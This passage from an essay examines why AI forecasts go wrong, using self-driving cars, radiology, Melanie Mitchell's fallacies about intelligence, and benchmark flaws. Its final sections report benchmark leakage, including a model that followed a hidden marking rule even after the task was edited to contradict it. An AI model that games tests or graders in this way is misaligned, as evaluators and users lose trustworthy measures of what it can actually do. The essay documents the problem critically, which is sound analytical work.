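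Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety before release. Developers had to rely partly on simulation and other methods, then gather evidence from trips with real passengers. This favours starting slowly in one or two cities and expanding faster if the results are good. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and one year to drive the next 10 million.

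### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his research on neural networks, said at a 2016 machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has already run off a cliff but hasn't looked down.

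The United States now has more radiologists than it did then. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that their number had grown by about 10% in ten years. AI Forecast Ledger cites the Neiman institute, which studies health policy, for a 17% rise over a different period, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, of which 1,470 had been open for more than sixty days.

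*Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, with Patrick O'Donnell, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer radiologic technologists than expected for its size. This shortage isn't evidence against Hinton's prediction, because he was talking about the doctors who interpret the images, not the technologists who operate the scanners.

Radiologists do use AI. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes how it can find abnormalities, measure tumours, move urgent scans to the front of the queue and sometimes draft a first interpretation. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support cut the work of reading mammograms by 44% and helped doctors find more cancers, though a radiologist still read every scan.

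Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that AI programs for detecting disease can slow radiologists down, because they have to work out which findings are real. Suppose 10 patients in 1,000 have a disease, and a program flags nine of them and 5% of the healthy patients. The radiologist then has about 59 alerts to check, of which about 50 are false. If she has to read all 1,000 scans anyway, the alerts may help her catch more disease, but they also add to her work.

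In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that radiologists would work with AI and become more efficient. This is consistent with his claim about what AI would be able to do, but not with his advice to stop training radiologists, which made sense only if hospitals would soon need fewer of them. The growing number of radiologists shows that the advice was bad, but it doesn't measure how well AI reads scans. On mammograms at least, Hinton was closer to right about what AI could do than one would guess from the number of radiologists.

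### A task is smaller than a job

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, says that people who predict the end of radiology confuse the task of reading scans with the whole job. Radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. Herpfer argues that when software speeds up the reading, radiologists spend more time on their other work.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. If reading takes up a share *s* of a radiologist's day, and AI lets her read *k* times as fast, the same work takes her

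(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

of a day. Suppose she spends half her time reading. If AI doubles her reading speed, she needs three quarters of a day and can handle a third more patients. Even if AI did all the reading instantly, she could handle only twice as many. Hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if demand grew by less than that. Demand has in fact been rising, as Americans have grown older and more of them have obtained health insurance.

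The difference matters less for taxi drivers, who spend most of their working time driving, the one task that AI has taken over. But people still have to clean and charge the cars, respond when the cars signal for help, and retrieve them when they break down.

### Who pays and who is responsible

American payment rules give hospitals a strong reason to keep radiologists. Medicare and Medicaid, the large public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, however accurate the software is. It is also unclear who would be responsible if software working alone missed a tumour.

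Responsibility also shifts when a car no longer has a human driver. In a Level 2 car, the person behind the wheel is supposed to prevent crashes. A company that removes that person can no longer blame an inattentive driver, so it has good reason to wait until it is confident in the system.

State laws influence where companies launch, but they don't explain the whole delay. Most of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, which restrict driverless cars less than other states. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with human supervisors. Its cars there didn't seem to be operating fully autonomously until August 2026, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). Tesla's own doubts about reliability probably held it back more than Texas regulators did.

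A driverless taxi also has to cover its costs. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. The company still has to pay for the car, the electricity and the wear on those trips.

### The planning fallacy

Engineers in 2015 knew that unusual situations would be difficult and that regulators would have questions, yet many gave dates only five years away. Psychologists call this habit the planning fallacy and have found it in people with much smaller projects. People expect their own project to finish sooner than similar projects did, even when they know how long those took.

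In a 1994 paper, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross described asking 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. They also asked for one date if everything went as well as it possibly could and another if everything went as badly as it possibly could.

| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| If everything went well | 27.4 |
| Best prediction | 33.9 |
| If everything went badly | 48.6 |
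| Actual time | 55.5 |

Only about 30% of the students finished their theses by the date they had predicted. On average, the theses took a week longer than the students' worst-case estimates.

In later experiments, students who explained their predictions mostly talked about their plans for the work and seldom mentioned earlier delays. When the researchers had them connect past experience with the present task, their predictions were no longer too early. People who predicted when somebody else would finish tended to guess too late. This suggests that people are too optimistic about their own work because they plan it by imagining the steps they intend to take and leave out interruptions.

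A carmaker's engineers were in a similar position to the students, with the added difficulty that nobody had ever finished such a project. The planning fallacy explains their forecasts better than it explains Hinton's. He wasn't planning to build a replacement for radiologists, and his mistake was mainly to treat reading scans as the whole job. The fallacy doesn't directly explain the newspaper headlines either, though reporters who relied on company schedules would have repeated the companies' error. It also doesn't show whether someone like Musk, who had money at stake, sincerely believed the date he gave.

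Waymo's current plans will be another test. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) adds that it reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. Waymo has already solved the hardest technical problems and has borrowed $5 billion for expansion, but the students' example is a reason to expect it to be late.

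### How long does deployment lag behind capability?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider delays like these normal. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes inventing AI methods from developing products, and both of these from adoption by users and organisations. Researchers can invent methods quickly, but companies then have to make reliable products, workers have to learn to use them, and managers and lawmakers have to change how work is organised. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its capabilities improve fast.

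"AI as Normal Technology" argues that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One example is a program that hospitals bought to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the developer's tests, but when outside researchers checked it in a hospital, it missed two thirds of cases. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in some of the cases it caught, doctors already suspected an infection.

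Driverless cars and radiology fit this account well. Six years after Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix, most Americans live outside its service areas. American hospitals still need a radiologist to sign off on scans that AI has read.

Chatbots spread much faster, and so did coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision. By October 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year six months after its general release. That much spending suggests that customers found it useful and weren't just curious.

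Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered part of this objection by arguing that counting users exaggerates adoption, because many people use a chatbot only occasionally. They cited a survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Even programming changed more slowly than some company leaders predicted. Dario Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger marks as missed. Still, AI use at work grew faster than most forecasters expected that year, and coding agents became a large business in months, so a delay of decades can't be a general rule.

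The delay seems to depend on how much harm a mistake can do and how many people have to agree before anyone can start. A programmer can try a coding agent immediately, test its work and delete whatever fails. She needs no new machinery and often no permission beyond her employer's. A company running driverless taxis needs cars, depots, insurance and, in some states, a permit, and it can't undo a fatal crash. The speed of adoption can also vary within one hospital, where a radiologist may use a chatbot to draft a letter within days of its release but still has to read every scan herself.

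## Which beliefs about intelligence make AI seem closer than it is?

Mitchell argued that people misjudge how hard an ability is to build because of three beliefs about intelligence: that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence, that whatever people find easy will be easy for machines, and that intelligence is all in the brain. Her other fallacy, the "wishful mnemonic", is about wording. She wrote in 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, so we can now compare her argument with what happened next.

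### From chess to general intelligence

When a machine does something impressive in a narrow area, people often assume that the field has moved that much closer to general intelligence. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this the "first-step fallacy". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticized the early optimists, took up the term and described the fallacy as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI since their first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon, when climbing taller trees would bring it slightly closer but never get it there.

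For decades, people took progress in chess as progress towards general intelligence. In 1958 Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Some sceptics shared this belief, including Douglas Hofstadter, who guessed in 1979 that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence.

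Deep Blue showed in 1997 that a program could win at chess without general intelligence. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead two moves by each player means considering about 35⁴, or 1.5 million, positions. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second. It couldn't play draughts, let alone hold a conversation, and searching faster would not have helped it do either.

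How much a success should change a forecast depends on how likely that success was anyway. Suppose that in 1990 someone gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within thirty years, which is odds of 1 to 9. She thinks that if it is on its way, a computer has a 90% chance of beating the chess champion by 2000. If she also thinks that fast searching might be enough to win, she might put the chance at 80% even if human-level AI is far off. Bayes' rule multiplies her odds by the ratio of the two probabilities:

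(1/9) × (0.9/0.8) = 1/8

Odds of 1 to 8 equal an 11% chance, so Deep Blue's victory should hardly change her forecast. But if she believes that chess requires general intelligence, she might replace the 80% with 10%. The same victory would then raise her forecast from 10% to 50%.

Experts can easily make this mistake because they choose the tasks and know how much effort each one took. *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, a 2021 blog post that rejects much of Mitchell's paper, agrees with her on this point. It argues that researchers fit their methods too closely to particular tasks, which makes the results look more general than they are. They then expect progress to continue at the same rate, when they should expect each further improvement to take more effort. But the post also points out that narrow methods can be useful elsewhere. DeepMind went quickly from AlphaGo, which played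 only Go, to MuZero, which also mastered chess and video games.

Mitchell's examples of the fallacy included praise for Deep Blue, for IBM's question-answering system Watson, and for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Someone had called GPT-3 a "step toward general intelligence", a description that looks much better now than it did in 2021. At the time, TechTalks' *4 key misunderstandings in AI* reported that nobody had built a system that could hold a long, open-ended conversation without losing coherence. It said this would take common sense, not just solutions to many smaller problems. Within a few years, larger models of the same general type, with more training, could hold such conversations and write software.

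The 2021 reviewer had guessed that GPT-3 was about 1% of a general intelligence and a chess program 0.001%, on the admittedly crude assumption that one in 100,000 intellectual tasks resembles chess. By that guess, GPT-3 was 1,000 times more general than a chess program. The figures are little more than a joke, but they draw attention to breadth, which Deep Blue lacked.

People still disagree about how far AI systems have come. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) notes that OpenAI went in just three years from announcing that its models were good at grade-school mathematics to announcing a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about fluid flow. The models took 88 hours to produce the solution. He still distrusts projecting the trend forward, because learning gets harder the more one already knows. In *Does AI already have human-level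 intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that they had confused performance on individual tasks with intelligence as a whole.

Marcus is right that solving one problem, even a famous one, doesn't prove general intelligence. But the case for today's models rests on thousands of different tasks, many of which nobody designed them for. Mitchell replied in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that their abilities are "jagged". A person who is good at one kind of problem is usually good at similar ones, but an AI system may do brilliantly on one and fail on the next. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that these models generalize "dramatically worse than people". Even so, the first-step fallacy is a much weaker objection to a system that does many things,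 though it is still a good warning about a system that does only one.

### Easy for people, hard for machines

Minsky summed up decades of disappointment in AI as "easy things are hard". Mitchell's examples of easy things were making sense of what we see, carrying on a conversation and walking down a crowded pavement without bumping into anyone. This pattern is known as Moravec's paradox, and it also made self-driving cars hard to finish. Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement was difficult or impossible.

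Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make them very good at it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought". He thought reasoning isn't especially difficult and only seems so because we are still bad at it.

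Computer experts are prone to this error too, because people can't observe most of what their own brains do. In Minsky's words, "we're least aware of what our minds do best." Simon thought that everything of interest in cognition took longer than 100 milliseconds, the time it takes to recognize your mother. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a pioneer of modern neural networks, gave businesses the rule of thumb that AI could probably automate, now or in the near future, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. Mitchell objected that Ng was vastly underestimating unconscious thought. A driver can see in less than a second that a child at the kerb is about to chase a ball, but relies on years of experience with children, balls and roads to do so.

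In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) improved on the evolutionary explanation. He argued that an ability is hard for computers when it is old and has also made a large difference to survival and reproduction, as sight and movement did. Age alone isn't enough, since basic communication is old and computers are far better than people at sending each other information. We misjudge difficulty, he added, because we tend to call a skill hard when the best people are much better at it than the average person. Natural selection leaves little variation in the abilities it has worked on most, so those look easy.

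Erdil predicted from this that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and research, software engineering, and writing novels before it could replace plumbers, surgeons or car mechanics. The prediction has held up well so far for mathematics and software. This also shows that Mitchell's account is incomplete, because people who assume that machines find the same things hard as we do will expect household robots too soon and mathematical proofs too late. The AI researchers who said in late 2024 that a famous open problem would take AI another thirty years may have been judging the problem by how hard mathematicians find it.

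Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox is real. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, he points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Judging how bright a picture is; noughts and crosses | Playing football |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs or share prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

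Researchers have little reason to discuss tasks that are easy for both people and AI, such as noughts and crosses, or tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. They talk about tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, such as football, and tasks that are hard for people but easy for AI, such as web search. If each of these four groups contained 100 tasks, knowing how hard a task is for people would not help in guessing how hard it is for AI. But someone who looked only at the two groups that interest researchers would find that every task easy for people was hard for AI, and vice versa.

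Narayanan also thinks Moravec was wrong about reasoning. The reasoning programs that Moravec praised worked only in small, closed worlds, such as stacking blocks according to fixed rules. Reasoning in law or science needs common sense, which is supposed to be hard for AI. Narayanan suggests that what matters may be whether a system can get fast and accurate feedback. A program can play millions of games of chess and learn who won each one, but it can't write millions of legal arguments and find out at once which are good.

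The results since January fit this suggestion quite well. AI has advanced very quickly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check much of the work by verifying proofs or running tests. Narayanan was much less convincing when he called superhuman AI reasoning a myth. Mathematics has fixed rules, as stacking blocks does, but finding a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for generations is a very different task.

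He also warned against assuming that robotics must stay hard. Computer vision used to be a standard example of Moravec's paradox, but people stopped mentioning it after 2012, when neural networks suddenly became much better at recognizing objects, using ideas that researchers had mostly worked out before Moravec's book appeared. Sceptics have been too sure about the limits of robot movement before. Papert (1968), in a hostile reply titled *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, reported that Dreyfus had argued that a computer-controlled arm couldn't be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. By 2024 a Google DeepMind robot was beating amateurs at the game.

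A robot can do well in a test and still be far from useful at home. A simulation leaves out many of the difficulties of a real room, and the parts on a production line vary far less than the contents of a kitchen. Small error rates also add up. A robot that handles 95% of objects correctly would get about 50 wrong when clearing away 1,000 plates and glasses.

Part of Moravec's paradox therefore still holds. AI can prove theorems that no person could, but it is still less reliable than an ordinary adult at handling objects. However, of Mitchell's three examples of things people find easy, conversation is no longer among the hardest for machines, and machine vision has improved enormously. The paradox described the order in which several abilities arrived, but not when the later ones would come.

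### Does intelligence need a body?

In 1976 Newell and Simon proposed that a "physical symbol system", roughly a digital computer, has everything that general intelligence requires. Researchers who preferred neural networks disagreed about symbols, but most also assumed that a mind doesn't need a body. Mitchell compared their networks to a brain in a vat, passively taking in data and sending out instructions.

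Mitchell countered this view with research on embodied cognition, the theory that thought depends on the body as well as the brain. Neuroscientists have found that the brain's systems for thinking are closely linked to those for sensing and moving. Linguists have found that people talk about abstract things in physical terms, as when they say they grasp an argument, fall behind with their work or feel close to a friend. She concluded that human intelligence is a strongly integrated system that includes emotions, a sense of self and common sense, and that it isn't clear that anyone could separate these parts.

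She thought that researchers who ignored all this would expect human-level AI as soon as computers were powerful enough. Her main example was a 2020 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the human brain. Erdil gives a simple version of the calculation. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each one fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and each firing does roughly the work of one arithmetic operation:

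10¹⁴ × (1 to 100) = 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second

The human brain does roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, about as many as a single H100, a chip that Nvidia designed for AI. Thirty years is about a billion (10⁹) seconds, so the brain does 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations by the age of thirty. Erdil wrote in 2024 that the leading AI systems already used at least that much computing power, and far more data, but were still worse than people at many tasks. He concluded that the brain must have better algorithms for those tasks.

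Mitchell was therefore right that matching the brain's processing power isn't enough, but Carlsmith hadn't said it was. His estimate applied only "given the right software", which he said might be very hard to create. Geoffrey Hinton was less careful when he remarked that networks were only a few orders of magnitude smaller than the brain and that "the hardware people will fix that".

The 2021 review calls her argument an appeal to a "special sauce" in human thought. Even if the body does some of our thinking, its author replied, a machine would need perhaps 2, 10 or 100 times as much computing power to make up for it. The resulting delay is easy to work out. If the computing power available to developers doubles every *T* years, getting *k* times as much takes

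*T* × log₂ *k*

years. For a factor of 100, that is about 13 years if the power doubles every two years and a little over 3 if it doubles every six months.

This reply assumes that the body matters only as extra processing power. A commenter on the post suggested a better reason to want a body, which is that it lets a learner experiment. A baby can push a block, then push it differently with everything else the same, and compare the results. Someone who only watches thousands of hours of video has to guess what caused what. A simulation might also let a learner experiment, and so might a robot that looks nothing like a person.

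Experience since 2021 counts heavily against the strong claim that intelligent behaviour needs a body, because models without bodies now converse, program and prove theorems. In 2022 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would "never approximate human intelligence", even if its training lasted until the heat death of the universe. Ilya Sutskever argued the opposite in 2023, saying that a system has to learn about the world to predict the next word well. For example, a model can better continue "She left the chocolate on the dashboard all afternoon, and by five it had" if it has learned something about sunlight, parked cars and chocolate. Today's models also learn from pictures, computer code and people's ratings of their answers, so they aren't a pure test of what language alone can teach.

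Mitchell's position has become more moderate. In March 2026 she told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that she was "agnostic" about whether intelligence requires a body, though she thought having one made learning more efficient. In The Yale Review that June, she accepted that language contains an enormous amount of information about the physical and social worlds. She still thought AI models' strange errors showed that any internal picture of the world they have is unlike ours. The claim about efficiency is easier to defend than her 2021 argument, because AI systems need far more data than a child. It also matters much less for how soon AI will arrive, since companies can often make up for inefficient learning by spending more.

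### What would prove Mitchell wrong?

Some readers of the 2021 paper complained that they couldn't tell when Mitchell expected human-level AI, or even whether she expected it later than researchers who gave dates. A more serious charge is that she named no ability that would refute her argument if machines acquired it. She listed things that machines couldn't yet do, but didn't say that she would change her mind if a machine managed them. They included charades, which takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking, and the common sense about space, time and cause that infants seem to have.

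She reasoned that a system could pass many tests without having the ability they were meant to measure. In 2026 she told Quanta Magazine that AI is an "alien intelligence" and that researchers should study it with methods psychologists use on babies and animals, who also can't explain how they reach their answers. This is sensible advice for finding out how AI systems work. But if the standard is a human kind of intelligence, a machine that works differently inside can't meet it, whatever it achieves.

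The 2021 review also accused Mitchell of thinking of AI as too much like a person, a mistake she had herself warned against. She doubted that a superintelligent machine could lack human common sense and emotions, because human reasoning is closely tied to them. The review argued that a machine need not share this feature of human minds, and that if it did need our biases and cultural knowledge, it would probably pick them up anyway, since models trained on human writing do so by default.

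### When a solved problem stops counting

People can also make the opposite mistake. Once a machine can do something, they often stop seeing it as a sign of intelligence. This is called the AI effect, and chess is the standard example. Many people thought chess required deep thought, but after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they tended to describe its play as mere calculation.

People sometimes have a good reason to change their minds. Deep Blue won by searching huge numbers of positions, and this taught people something about chess. In other cases the argument is circular. *Climbing mountains we cannot name*, a 2026 essay, gives the example of someone who says that AI can't really think because thinking is something machines can't do. No evidence about what the machine does can affect this argument.

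The definition can also move in the other direction. Marcus accuses Chen and colleagues of finding human-level intelligence in today's systems only by redefining it. The definition now matters commercially too. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in October 2025. Microsoft has the right to use OpenAI's technology first in its products until OpenAI says it has reached AGI. An expert panel now has to verify any such announcement, so it will have to decide what counts as AGI.

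The AI effect leads people to underestimate progress because it hides successes. Suppose that in 2016 someone listed ten tasks that only an intelligent machine could do, and that AI had done six of them by 2026. If she crossed off each task when AI did it, she would see that AI had done more than half of her list in ten years. If she instead decided each time that the task had never needed intelligence and replaced it with a harder one, she would still have ten unsolved tasks in 2026 and might conclude that AI was as far away as ever.

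Anecdotes about chess, like Mitchell's collection of failed predictions, show that people make this mistake, but not how often. The mistake also can't fully explain why so many forecasts in the 2020s were too low. The forecasters who underestimated scores on FrontierMath had agreed in advance what would count, and nobody could change the questions after the machines had answered them.

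## Why do names, test scores and first impressions overstate what AI can do?

Mitchell's remaining fallacy is about how programs are named and described. If the words suggest a human ability, people may credit a program with the whole ability when it has only a small part. Test scores and personal experience can also lead people to overrate AI. Someone who overrates today's systems for any of these reasons will probably also expect the next ones too soon.

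### Words borrowed from the mind

Programmers name each part of a program to remind themselves what it is for, and AI researchers in the 1970s liked names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. Drew McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), he objected that a researcher who calls a routine UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to prove and may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the routine G0034 instead, to see whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it performed some part of understanding.

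Suppose a shop's email program has a routine called UNDERSTAND_COMPLAINT, which forwards any message containing the word "refund" to the accounts department. If the routine were called G0034 instead, it would be clear that it only forwards messages containing that word, and nobody would expect it to handle a customer who writes, "I'd like my money back."

Today's best systems would lose much less from the change of name. If Anthropic renamed Claude "G0034", people would lose only what they had inferred from the old name, and mathematicians would still have a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

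Mitchell found the same habit in later descriptions of AI. An IBM executive said the company's Watson program could "read all of the health-care texts in the world in seconds". The lead researcher on AlphaGo said that in one match the program "thought it would win" only towards the end. Mitchell accepted that the researchers knew this was shorthand, but she thought it could mislead reporters and the public, and influence experts' own expectations without their noticing.

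LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that the AI industry benefits from words that have both a technical and an everyday meaning. A company can say that its model "reasons", and customers and investors will take the word in its everyday sense. If a critic objects, the company can reply that it meant only that the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. LaCroix and colleagues call this practice "glosslighting". One of their examples is the paper that made "chain-of-thought" prompting popular, which left open whether the network was "actually reasoning" but used the phrase "elicits reasoning" in its title. They don't think every speaker means to deceive, but they object that researchers and companies benefit from a misunderstanding they could easily foresee.

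LaCroix and colleagues support this argument with examples of how people use the words, but they did not measure what readers conclude from those words. The everyday meaning may also fit better than it used to. When a model works through a proof that experts accept, it is hard to find a better word than "reasoning".

A more exact description is often easy to write. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, recommends that researchers describe a high score on a multiple-choice test as a high score on that test, not as "language understanding". But critics of hype can be inexact too. Thais also wrote that companies had tested only a handful of prototype self-driving vehicles on public roads, although Waymo had opened its driverless taxi service in Phoenix four years earlier.

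People see minds even in programs they know are simple. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for keywords and fitted parts of it into stock replies. If someone typed that her brother ignored her, ELIZA might ask her to say more about her family, because it had a rule linking "brother" to "family". Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with ELIZA she asked him to leave the room. Douglas Hofstadter later named this tendency the "ELIZA effect", as Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) recount in *Method, Mind, and Morality*.

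Experiments have produced mixed results on whether describing AI in human-like terms makes people trust it more. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, some in human-like terms and some in plainer ones. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human-like terms. Trust seemed to depend more on the combination of product type and the kind of human-like language.

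In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) told participants that a chatbot was like a certain kind of person, such as a toddler or a trained professional, before they used it. A hidden person wrote the chatbot's replies without knowing which description each participant had seen. People were more eager to try a chatbot described as competent, but those who used one rated it lower than others rated a chatbot described as less able. The description had raised their expectations, and the chatbot disappointed them. So people may soon correct an exaggerated idea of a product by trying it, but they can't do this with one a company has only announced.

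### High scores without the skill

Mitchell extended McDermott's complaint from programs to tests. Researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to measure, such as "reading comprehension" or "general language understanding". By 2021, AI systems had beaten the human scores on several benchmarks, and news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than people at reading. But the human scores typically came from people doing small paid jobs online, and the tests covered only very limited versions of the skills. Many of the tests also contained shortcuts, patterns that let a program find the right answer without the skill.

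Thais cites a test in which BERT, a Google language model from 2018, had to choose which of two unstated assumptions would make an argument work. BERT scored 77%, only three points below the average for untrained people. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao then found that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. When they altered the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT did no better than chance.

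A model could score well on some visual tests without looking at anything, just by learning which answers are usually right. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that "2" is the right answer to over half of the counting questions on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding. On another test, a model has to say which of two objects is closer. Books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions about them, and a bookcase was the closer object in none of the 42 questions about bookcases.

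In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) took a small language model that can't process images and trained it on the public practice questions from ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, after removing the X-rays. On test questions it hadn't been trained on, the model beat every leading AI system they compared it with, even though those systems had access to the images. It also beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average, and some of its explanations were as convincing as those written by people.

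The wording of a question can give away information. For example, asking where the fluid is in a patient's chest reveals that there is fluid. If most such questions in the practice set have the same answer, a model can learn to give that answer every time.

Asadi and colleagues also gave four leading models the questions from six visual benchmarks without the pictures. On average the models kept 70–80% of their usual scores, and they often described details of images that nobody had shown them. This ratio makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because it ignores lucky guesses. Suppose each question has four options, so that guessing earns 25%, and a model scores 60% with the pictures and 45% without them. It keeps 45/60, or 75%, of its score, but only

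(45 − 25)/(60 − 25) = 57%

of its advantage over guessing.

The X-ray experiment shows that a model can pass the test without looking at the X-rays. The leading systems may still use them, but a hospital can't tell from a score on that test how well a program reads scans. The Swedish mammography trial is much better evidence because it counted the cancers that doctors found in real patients.

### When the answers leak

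AI companies train their models on large amounts of text from the web, where many benchmarks and their answers are public. *CoEval* (2026) describes a small experiment on how much this can affect test scores. The researchers trained a weak model to memorize 200 public science questions, then tested it on those and on 100 new ones.

| | Public questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before the extra training | 62.5% | 53% |
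| Small model afterwards | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, a stronger model | 84.5% | 81% |

After the extra training, the small model overtook GPT-4o mini on the public questions but still trailed it on the new ones. Its score on the new questions also rose by 21 points, so some of the improvement was real. But the gap between its two scores grew from about 10 points to 26, so about 16 points of its perfect score on the public questions came from memorizing the answers.

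Researchers have found the same problem in models that companies have released. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) covers four public "base" models, which have not yet had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers gave each one a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base sometimes wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the right answers, and in one case reproduced a typing error from the original. In all, it reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of those in OpenBookQA, a science quiz.

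The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every question that it had reproduced as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last, while two of the others barely changed. However, this is a harsh way to mark, because a model might have solved a leaked question anyway. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. It had reproduced 80.1% of the questions, which left only 19.9% on which it could earn anything. Its success rate on those was

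17.2/19.9 = 86%

or just five points below its original score. It may have seen some of those questions in training too, without reproducing them word for word. The leaks may therefore have added much less than 16.6 points to ERNIE's average, but only a test with new questions could settle how much. As *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes, leaked questions don't help every model equally, and higher scores don't necessarily change the ranking.

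Small changes to familiar tasks can also reveal that a model has adapted to a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares results on 89 programming tasks with results on altered versions. The success rate of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the altered tasks may have been harder. But on another test, Kimi K3.1 sometimes listed rules from the hidden marking scheme as if they were part of its instructions. When researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model still followed the hidden rule.

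A faulty test can also make AI look worse than it is. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on that benchmark, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. Every model the company had checked for leaks could reproduce the official solution or the exact wording of some problems. But engineers also reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In many cases the automatic tests rejected correct solutions. The faulty problems made up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers would have struggled to score much above 84%. This may partly explain why the forecasts of 88% by the AI Digest's respondents and 85% by *AI 2027* proved too high.

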